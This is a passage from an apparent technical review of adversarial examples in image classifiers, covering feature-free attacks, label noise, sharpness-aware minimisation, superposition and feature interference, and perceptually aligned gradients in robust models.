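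Their controls test the image processing rather than the selection of images. Splitting a jammed image into its frequencies and recombining them preserved the wrong prediction in 99.9% of cases, so the processing itself does not cause the recovery. Cropping also restored some correct predictions, both with all six resizing methods they tried and when they painted over the border instead. But they do not report a test of selection, which would filter images that one standard model gets wrong and a second standard model gets right. If about a third of those recovered too, the jammed set would need no special explanation. Without this test, the share of the 31.8% that comes from misleading fine detail is unknown.

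The grafting result has a similar gap. A hybrid counts as a success only if the model assigns it one particular class out of 1,000, even though the hybrid keeps the coarse structure of an image that the model had classified correctly. A low success rate is therefore unsurprising, and grafting fine detail from correctly classified images might not raise it. The 0.17% rate does fit the idea that non-robust features are fragments of larger patterns and lose their effect in the wrong place.

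## Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

An attack can also succeed without changing any feature that predicts the class. Researchers call such an adversarial example a bug, and it exploits a quirk of one trained model. Nakkiran's 2019 comment, which also criticised the definition of non-robust features, described a way to produce these examples on purpose.

### Attacking one network while satisfying ten others

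Ordinary PGD lowers the attacked network's loss for a target class t, and this may put real features of that class into the image. Turning a dog into an aeroplane could make the picture slightly bluer, for example, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted only the part of the perturbation that has nothing to do with aeroplanes. He trained ten more networks with the same ResNet-18 architecture as the attacked network f, each from different random weights, and ran PGD on the combined loss

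L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x + δ, y)

Lowering the first term pushes f towards the wrong class t, and lowering the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class y. If a perturbation adds something that the ten networks associate with aeroplanes, the second term rises, so the attack avoids it.

Nakkiran used CIFAR-10 and 10 attack steps, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the usual size. He tested transfer on a newly trained network outside the ten, and counted an attack as successful only if that network predicted the target class. He also built a version of D_det from each attack and trained a new network on it. In the table, the share of ordinary test images assigned to their true class reflects learning from the perturbations, and the share assigned to the next class reflects learning from the shapes.

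| Attack | Success on f | Transfer | True class after D_det training | Next class after D_det training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Combined loss, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Combined loss, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

For almost every image, therefore, some perturbation within the budget fools f but rarely fools another network in the same way. A network trained on images with these perturbations learns from the shapes rather than from the perturbations.

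Crawford and colleagues repeated the training experiment and got 7.8% accuracy on the true classes with D_det and 11.3% with D_rand. The D_rand figure is easier to interpret because the combined loss can strengthen features of the true class as well as leave out features of the target class. In D_det, the strengthened features always appear with the same wrong label, which lowers accuracy further. In D_rand, they are unrelated to the label, so an accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing means the new network learned almost nothing about the target classes from the perturbations.

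### Ordinary PGD gives a less clear preference

The original D_det network relied more on the perturbations than on the shapes (43.7% against 16.2%). Engstrom and colleagues reply that if PGD had leaked only a small amount of non-robust features into the images, the network should still have relied mainly on the shapes.

Nakkiran's L-infinity result with ordinary PGD shows the pattern they would expect from a small leak, with 40.4% for the next class and 23.7% for the true one. His L2 result favours the perturbations, but only by six points and with a much larger budget than theirs. He used a smaller network and a tenth as many attack steps, which may explain the difference. Either way, the preference for non-robust features depends on the details of the experiment and is not a general property of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

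The claim that perturbations can teach useful features does not depend on this preference. Nakkiran's two L-infinity datasets had the same photographs, labels and perturbation budget, but training on the ordinary PGD version gave 23.7% accuracy on the true classes, while training on the combined-loss version gave 2.5%. The difference must come from what the perturbations contain.

### Adversarial squares

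Nakkiran also constructed a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is a CIFAR-sized square that is entirely white (+1) or entirely black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to every pixel value, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that checks whether the average pixel value is positive identifies the colour correctly under any L-infinity perturbation smaller than 0.9.

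A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01, which is 0.5% of the range from black to white and about a sixth of the maximum usually allowed on CIFAR-10, then changed its prediction for almost every test image. The network had still been robust after the first of its 20 passes through the data.

A mislabelled white square differs from the other white squares only in its noise. To fit the wrong label, the network must become very sensitive to small patterns in that noise, and an attacker can exploit this sensitivity on other images. Nakkiran reports that the effect requires both the pixel noise and the label noise.

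Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that fitting mislabelled training images can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. They assume that most images lie in dense clusters, each containing a single class, and that the training set is large enough for every cluster to include a mislabelled image. Any classifier that fits all the labels is then vulnerable throughout these clusters, because an attacker can move any image in a cluster onto the mislabelled one.

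This proof explains only part of what happened with the squares. The noise varies independently across 3,072 pixel values, so even the nearest mislabelled square of the same colour typically differs from a test image by about 0.19 in at least one value. An attacker who has to reach that square needs a perturbation budget about 19 times as large as the one that fooled Nakkiran's network.

The same gap appears in a stronger theorem by Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. It drops the assumption about clusters and applies to any data in a bounded region. If N balls with a radius of half the perturbation budget are enough to cover the region, and a fraction q of the labels is wrong, then a classifier that fits m training labels is vulnerable on at least a quarter of the data, with probability 1 − p, once

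m ≥ (8N / q) · log(2N / p)

For MNIST and a budget of 0.2, they estimate that this would take at least 10^784 images, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also prove that no theorem can lower the requirement much without further assumptions, because for some distributions, some classifiers fit every wrong label and remain robust. Much of the vulnerability must therefore come from how networks fit wrong labels, or from special properties of the data.

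Real datasets have wrong labels too. Sanyal and colleagues found several in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adversarially trained networks did not fit some of them. These networks also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels, which may partly explain their lower clean accuracy. But removing the wrong labels did not make standard networks robust, and Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling mistakes harm robustness less than random errors at the same rate. Label noise probably contributes much less to the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers than to that of Nakkiran's network.

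### Agreement that both kinds exist

Engstrom and colleagues accept Nakkiran's examples and say they never meant to rule out feature-free attacks. They argue only that networks would still be vulnerable to attacks on useful features if every quirk were removed. They add that standard networks are not vulnerable on the squares when there is no label noise or overfitting, which supports their view that the data matters.

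Ilyas et al. regard transfer between models as the sign that an attack uses features. Nakkiran's conclusion is compatible with theirs. He thinks standard PGD finds features, but that an attacker who looks for feature-free examples can find many. How often ordinary attacks produce each kind remained an open question.

### How often each kind occurs

Crawford and colleagues used transfer to estimate this. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different random weights and averaged the copies' predicted probabilities into a single output F. They then scored each successful attack, which turned an image x of class y into an image x′ that the attacked network assigned to class t:

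score = JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / average JS between ordinary images of classes y and t

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' output as much as replacing the image with a real one of class t would. A score near 0 means the copies' output barely changed.

The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, the loosest of the three cut-offs. The attacks used 100-step targeted PGD on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets, and the robust model's adversarial training used a budget of 8/255.

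| Budget | Standard model, accuracy under attack | Standard model, score below 0.10 | Robust model, accuracy under attack | Robust model, score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most weak attacks on the standard model seem to carry no useful feature, while attacks at the usual budget almost always change features that the copies share. The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, and the 64.3% falls to 23.1% when the cut-off is 0.01 instead of 0.10. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of attack lie on a spectrum.

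The shares also don't show how many images each attack fooled. The standard model classified 94.1% of unmodified images correctly, so low-scoring attacks fooled roughly 18% of all test images at 1/255, 36% at 3/255 and 14% at 5/255. The feature-free perturbations available at 3/255 still exist at 5/255, because a larger budget allows every smaller perturbation. But PGD keeps lowering the loss after the prediction has changed, and with more room it evidently does so by changing shared features. The 0.2% at 8/255 therefore reflects which perturbations PGD finds, not which ones exist. When Nakkiran searched for perturbations that do not transfer, he succeeded on 98.6% of images with the same budget.

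The figures at 8/255 are also not evidence that adversarial training makes feature-free attacks more common, because the robust model's features take a larger perturbation to change, which makes 8/255 a weak attack on it. It is fairer to compare the models at budgets that leave them with similar accuracy. At 1/255, the standard model's accuracy is 66.5% and the share of low-scoring attacks is 64.3%. At 8/255, the robust model's accuracy is 61.6% and the share is 36.6%. Adversarial training therefore appears to protect against both kinds of attack. The proportions differ between datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, only 9.4% of successful attacks on the robust model at 8/255 scored below 0.10.

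### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If feature-free attacks and attacks on features are separate weaknesses, it should be possible to reduce one without the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced to improve accuracy on ordinary images, appears to do this. It looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of E[ L(θ + v, x, y) ]

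The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but the worst-case change v applies to the weights, while the images stay as they are. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a distance r in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient again at this point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

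SAM takes about twice the computation of standard training. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, it reduced test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. It also made networks less sensitive to wrong labels in the training data.

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He et al., 2024) found that SAM also improves robustness. SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4% at an L2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual one, and raised clean accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training reached 57.5% under the same attack, but its clean accuracy was only 64.2%.

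One argument is that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) makes networks rely more on robust features. A layer multiplies its input x by weights W, so changing either one changes the result, and a network that tolerates changes to its weights may also tolerate changes to its input. The supporting analysis uses the toy problem of one strong feature and many weak ones, and calculates the ratio of the weight on the strong feature to the weight on the weak ones. Adversarial training with a budget ε multiplies the ratio from standard training by η / (η − ε), which doubles it at ε = η/2. SAM multiplies it by about 1 + (2/3)r², an increase of less than 1% at r = 0.1. The predicted effect of SAM is in the right direction but looks too small to explain the experimental result.

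Crawford and colleagues tested the claim by measuring how large a perturbation has to be to change the shared features. They computed attacks from the gradients of the copies, so that the perturbations would use what the copies have in common, and recorded the smallest one that fooled the network itself. On CIFAR-10, SAM made the features no more robust than standard training did. The average L-infinity size was 0.013 for both, compared with 0.051 for adversarial training, and the average L2 size was 0.38 for both, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training.

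It did reduce the number of feature-free attacks. At 1/255, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and the share below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%. Accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255. It rose only from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255, and not at all at 5/255. This fits the other measurements, because an average perturbation of 0.013, or about 3.3 brightness levels, is enough to change the features of either network.

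The likely reason is that feature-free examples occupy narrow pits in the loss. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the wrong class around a few images. It rose steeply around a feature-free example. Around an example that used features, it was about as flat as around an ordinary photograph. They also applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes from training to adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target class 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct class.

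Narrow pits probably depend on precise weight values, so sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a model to tolerate small changes to its weights, would tend to smooth them out. SAM would leave a non-robust feature in place, because the feature helps to classify many training images and can survive those changes.

### Real features can fail to transfer

All these estimates assume that an attack uses no feature if it leaves separately trained copies unaffected. This assumption may fail for weak attacks, which mostly succeed on borderline images. Suppose the attacked network gives "dog" a probability of 51%, while the copies give it 80% on average. A perturbation that slightly weakens a real dog feature could lower these figures to 49% and 78%. The attacked network would change its answer, but the score would be far below 0.10, so the attack would count as feature-free. Such cases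 could inflate the 64.3% at 1/255, where two thirds of the images withstood the attack.

A network may also use a real feature that its copies do not. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives an artificial example in which a linear model and a quadratic model distinguish handwritten threes from sevens. On the original images, more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every three and equal signs in every seven. The product of these pixels predicts the class perfectly, but only the quadratic model can compute it. Both models remained vulnerable, but to different perturbations, and neither attack transferred. The transfer criterion would have classified the attack on the quadratic model as feature-free, although the attack reversed a perfect predictor.

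Those models belong to different families, but networks with the same architecture, like those Crawford and colleagues compared, can differ too. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained three ResNet-20 networks together on CIFAR-10, teaching each one to ignore the non-robust patterns that the others used. Each network remained vulnerable, but only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one also fooled another. They conclude that the networks had learned different non-robust features, although low transfer alone could also mean that the networks had different quirks.

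Independent training can have a similar but milder effect. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) compared ten ResNet-34 networks trained from different random weights and found that they used different parts of a picture to recognise a car. If the attacked network relies on headlights and the four copies mostly rely on wheels, an attack on the headlights could get a low score.

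Transfer therefore depends on which networks are compared. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, so testing between the two kinds would make many attacks look feature-free even if they transfer well among supervised networks. Transfer could also make an attack look as if it carries a useful feature when it doesn't, because networks with similar internal geometry might share a weakness unrelated to any such feature.

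Training a new network on the perturbed images is a more direct test, because it checks whether the perturbations help to classify ordinary photographs. The results of 7.8% and 11.3% support the assumption for examples designed not to transfer, but it may not hold for the low-scoring examples from ordinary PGD at 1/255. If a new network trained on those images and their target classes learned to recognise ordinary photographs, the measure would be counting some attacks on real features as feature-free.

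## Interference between features inside the network

If networks with similar internal geometry can share a weakness, the cause might be how they store features rather than fragile patterns in the photographs. Several researchers have developed this idea into a separate explanation of adversarial examples, in which a network is fragile because it packs many features into few dimensions.

### More features than dimensions

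A layer with d activations turns each image into a point in d-dimensional space. Under a common assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in this space. If v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and a_i is how strongly the image activates it, the layer's activations are

h = Σ a_i v_i

Later layers read feature j by projecting h onto its direction:

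v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all other features i

The term a_j is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the other features. If all the directions are perpendicular, the interference is zero. But a d-dimensional space has only d perpendicular directions, so if a network stores more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that it is common in image classifiers. For example, a ResNet-18 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 activations.

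Superposition does little harm on ordinary images, because each image activates only a few features and their overlaps are small. A network can also subtract a constant from each readout and set negative results to zero, which removes weak interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can overcome both protections by activating many interfering features at once.

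Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. The typical overlap between two directions is then at least 0.2, however they are arranged. Let every overlap be 0.2 or −0.2, and let the attacker change each feature's activation by up to 0.05. If the sign of each change matches the sign of the overlap, the readout of the target feature moves by

0.05 + 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.04

A feature that is absent from the image now looks fully present, although no activation changed by more than 0.05. Without overlaps, the same attacker could change the readout by only 0.05.

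The attacker's advantage from superposition depends on the norm. These 100 changes have an L2 length of 0.5. An attacker limited to that L2 length could move the readout by 0.5 without superposition and by about 1.1 with it. Superposition therefore makes the L-infinity attack about 21 times as strong, but the L2 attack only 2.2 times as strong. An attacker has further opportunities in a network with many layers, because the false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

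### Changing superposition in a toy network

Gorton and Lewis tested the argument on a small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). The network compresses 100 input features into 20 activations and reconstructs the inputs from those activations. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. When most features are absent, the network learns to store more features than it has dimensions to store them in, but it stores few when features are usually present, because interference would spoil the reconstruction.

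Researchers trained 30 networks at different sparsity levels. They attacked each one with a single gradient step, using an L2 budget of 10% of the average input's length, and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Vulnerability increased with the number of features per dimension. With a second attack, calculated directly from the network's weights, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

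Vulnerability dipped at one point, where the networks stored features in pairs with opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but each feature in such a pair interferes mostly with its partner, and the network can set this interference to zero because it is negative.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against them, since inputs with fewer active features ought to be harder to attack. They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced superposition at a given sparsity. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the robust one had about half the average overlap of the standard one. But robust networks withstood attacks better than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the directions seems to matter as well as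 their number.

### Predicting an attack from the geometry

Stevinson and colleagues studied a classification task that let them recompute the correct class after an attack. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input x into m activations, h = W x, and gives each of k classes the score w_c · h. An attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction while the correct class stays the same.

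The best attack on this network has a simple formula. A perturbation δ changes the lead of class t over the correct class y by

(w_t − w_y) · W δ = δ · Wᵀ(w_t − w_y)

For a fixed L2 length, the change is largest when δ points in the direction Wᵀ(w_t − w_y). If a third class overlaps with w_t − w_y, this attack changes the evidence for that class too.

PGD found almost the same perturbations as the formula. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because every gradient step in a linear network is a weighted sum of vectors of the form Wᵀ(w_t − w_y), whether or not the classes overlap. Square Attack is a more informative check because it computes no gradients. With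 90 classes, the similarity between its perturbations and the formula's was 0.55.

The better evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability comes from removing it. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy fell steadily:

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
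|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The same setting may explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar separately trained networks became by changing which inputs tended to be active together. With independent inputs, each network arranged its 7 classes differently in 2 dimensions, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the researchers linked the inputs in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When they arranged the classes in a circle, so that neighbours were often active together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

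This makes transfer less useful as a sign that an attack manipulates fragile patterns in the data. In this task, the inputs determine the correct class exactly, and a network with enough capacity resists the attacks. Yet attacks on networks with too little capacity transfer almost perfectly if the networks share a geometry. Crawford and colleagues would say that these attacks use features, because the attacks would change the predictions of separately trained copies of the network.

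### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They measured how a perturbation affected classes other than the original and the target, and compared these effects with the overlaps between the class directions. A correlation of 1 would mean the overlaps fully predicted the relative effects. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

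| Width of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

With a narrow layer, the overlaps between classes predict the side effects of an attack well. An attack that turns a truck into a car might also lower the score for "horse" and raise the score for "ship". But giving all ten classes their own dimension barely improved accuracy under attack. Among images the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterward fell from about 20% at width 2 to about 15% at width 10.

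Stevinson and colleagues use the accuracy figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. The figures also show that crowding in the last layer does not cause these classifiers' fragility. Superposition in earlier layers might be responsible, but the experiment did not vary it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

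Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. More superposition should make accurate reconstruction harder, because there are more features to represent and they overlap more. At every sparsity level they tried, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of a standard one, and reconstruction accuracy increased with the budget used in adversarial training.

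Activations that vary along only a few directions are easier to reconstruct, so easier reconstruction need not come from reduced superposition, the only explanation the researchers could think of. Such low-dimensional activations can have more interference. In the vision transformers, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, while the correlation between overlaps and attack effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

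PGD also increased the average number of active autoencoder features in the last block of the ResNet18 from 126 to 351, while the weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference would produce this increase, but so would an attack that adds many small non-robust features to the image. No one can yet change superposition directly in a network like this, so the causal evidence comes from toy models.

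### What adversarial training discards

Adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that this happens because the training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

Elimadi used the network with 100 features and 20 activations, but multiplied the values of 30 features by 6.0 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones at all four sparsity levels tested. Standard training kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

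The experimental design makes this result hard to avoid. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, or between 0.9 and 1.4 in these experiments, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker can overwhelm any weak feature, and the network loses little by ignoring it. The task is also reconstruction, so the features are not used to predict a class and are non-robust only because they are weak.

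An earlier experiment in the same paper also complicates the proposal. All 100 features in that experiment had the same strength and distribution, so none was more fragile than another in the data. Adversarial training still dropped more features than standard training did, and it tended to drop those with more harmful interference, so crowding alone can evidently cause a network to drop a feature.

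### Fragile mixtures without crowding

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) earlier described a related weakness in *Feature Purification* that does not require superposition. Each of their inputs combines only a few of d perpendicular patterns in a d-dimensional space, so every pattern has its own dimension. The input's label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths.

"Feature Purification: How Adversarial Training Performs Robust Deep Learning" proves that standard training gives many neurons in a two-layer network one main pattern, plus a tiny amount of many others. The paper calls this addition a dense mixture. It builds up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that correlates best with the labels on average, and that direction contains every pattern.

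A typical input barely activates the mixture because it contains few of the patterns, but a perturbation can contain all of them with matching signs. If d is 10,000 and the mixture has equal amounts of each pattern, a perturbation in the mixture's direction activates it about 100 times as much as a typical input of the same length.

The network in the theorem classifies unmodified inputs almost perfectly, but its robust accuracy is close to zero, even with unlimited training data. Adversarial training with a one-step attack removes the mixtures and makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size. Allen-Zhu and Li call this purification because it preserves most of each learned feature. They found the same tendency in real networks trained on CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-34, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from zero to over 42%, while most neurons' weights remained highly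 correlated with their earlier values.

The purified network in the theory filters out weak signals, which stops many small changes from adding up. MeanSparse imposes this on a trained network, but its apparent gain in robustness disappeared under an attack adapted to it.

The damaging perturbation in the theorem depends on the data, not on the network's random initial weights, so it transfers between networks. It adds or subtracts all the patterns, weighted by how they relate to the label. This weighted sum is a useful non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, much like the average of 10,000 weak features in the toy problem. Allen-Zhu and Li see their theorem as strong support for the view that accurate features can be fragile. But a network can be both accurate and robust on the same data, so the fragile solution comes partly from standard training.

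### Can interference explain learning from relabelled images?

The accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. Any readout v_j · h is a function of the image, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature if it predicts the class and a small perturbation can reverse it. Superposition is therefore one way a network can acquire such features.

Stevinson and colleagues disagree with the data-based account about where fragility comes from. They argue that the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it interferes with others, and their toy task shows that this is possible. But the average of many weak features is fragile no matter how a network stores it, because an attacker can reverse the evidence in the input itself.

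The D_det result is a harder test of the interference explanation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial examples because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. They do not test this, and whether the explanation works depends on which features interfere.

If a network's direction for frogs overlaps with its direction for brick walls, an attack that makes it classify a dog as a frog might add a faint brick texture to the image. A new network trained on such images could learn to associate brick texture with the label "frog", but this would not help it recognise ordinary frogs. This is essentially Goh's mixture of a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The D_det result rules out this kind of mixture as a full explanation.

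Now suppose the frog direction overlaps with one for wet leaves, because frogs and wet leaves often appear together. The perturbation would add a pattern that does help identify frogs in ordinary photographs, and a new network could learn from it. Networks seem to arrange features partly in this way. Stevinson and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together, and that the pattern of overlaps was much the same in separately trained networks.

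Interference alone therefore cannot explain learning from relabelled adversarial examples. It could explain why a small perturbation has a large effect on the first network, but the second network has to learn from correlations in the photographs. Dense mixtures provide these correlations because they contain the patterns that predict the label. With such mixtures, the attack also moves an input much further along the mixture than ordinary inputs vary, so a network should be able to learn the correct rule even from swapped labels.

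### Neurons with one job

Much of the interest in superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. The essay presents a working hypothesis based on image and language models. Cammarata estimates that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

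In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons add to a language model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

These findings count against the idea that networks routinely pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. They do not rule out superposition in the sense of the readout formula, which concerns directions in a layer's activation space. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap explain that a transformer neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the shared set of activations that all layers read and write. The CIFAR-10 vision transformers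 of Stevinson and colleagues have 18,432 such neurons, 1,536 in each of 12 layers, but the residual stream has only 384 dimensions. Even if every neuron represented only one concept, most of their output vectors would have to overlap with others.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) also argue that features in general would interfere in the residual stream even if researchers could identify them perfectly. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, where it would create too much noise.

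A model's behavior on ordinary inputs is also weak evidence about the worst case. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of a Qwen model that vary from word to word, and its loss on text rose by only 2.9%. This is compatible with the superposition paper, because weak activations mostly cancel on ordinary text but an attacker can align them. Larger models may also give an attacker more neurons to exploit. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), although those neurons are a smaller share of the total.

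The readout formula assumes that a direction keeps the same meaning at any strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. The formula may therefore poorly predict how large changes in activations affect a real network, though adversarial perturbations often start out small.

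The evidence conflicts most sharply for image models. Toy models predict that a crowded network will store unrelated features in overlapping directions, but Cammarata reports that networks with less room learn broader concepts, such as one car neuron that covers many kinds of car. Changes to the architecture of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret without changing the model's size or training data. Adversarial attacks on the original and changed versions would help test whether interference causes fragility. If both were equally fragile, unrelated concepts sharing neurons in that layer could not be the main cause.

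## What the input gradients of robust models look like to people

Researchers use the name "perceptually aligned gradient" for three kinds of picture:

- A gradient map displays one input gradient as an image. It counts as aligned if people can make out the object in the photograph.
- A large perturbation is the result of many gradient steps towards another class, with a budget far above the one used in training. It counts as aligned if people see the new class.
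- A generated image comes from the same kind of search, but the starting point is noise or a blurry seed instead of a photograph.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, define alignment by how an image changes when someone follows the gradient of a class score step by step. This definition covers large perturbations and generated images but not gradient maps. A map is the easiest of the three to get right because it can be readable just by following edges already in the photograph, as would the output of an edge detector that uses no class information. Gradients that turn a dog into a bird have to add a beak and wings that the photograph lacks.

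### Gradient maps and large perturbations

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues displayed the input gradients of the loss for standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet. They did no processing except rescaling and, for the colour images, clipping extreme values. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients were strongest along edges and other visible parts of the object.

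Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with much larger budgets than the networks had met in training. On restricted ImageNet the L2 budget was 40, compared with 1 in training, and on CIFAR-10 it was 4.7, compared with 0.314. The images made with robust networks often looked like members of another class, while those made with standard networks at the same budget looked like noisy versions of the original. With robust networks, gradually blending the original into the perturbed image even gave plausible intermediate pictures. These results are also some evidence that adversarial training does not work by blocking the gradients that attacks need, since following those gradients changes the image in meaningful ways. The experiments rest on a small number of example images, and Tsipras and colleagues called them exploratory.

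The pattern has since appeared in other tasks. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that the gradients of adversarially trained face recognisers trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of a face. The gradients of a recogniser trained with negative label smoothing, a privacy defence that uses no adversarial examples, also traced facial features. The comparison covers only two people's faces, each at two stages of an attack.

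### Generating images with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used gradients to make new pictures. To generate an image of class y, they drew a random seed x₀ and used PGD to solve

x = argmin over ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x′, y)

The only network used was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had never been taught to generate images. It was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, yet it produced recognisable pictures of many of the 1,000 classes. The paper shows randomly chosen examples.

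The seeds came from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real images of class y, so each seed already had roughly the right colours in roughly the right places. The classifier only had to add the object's details.

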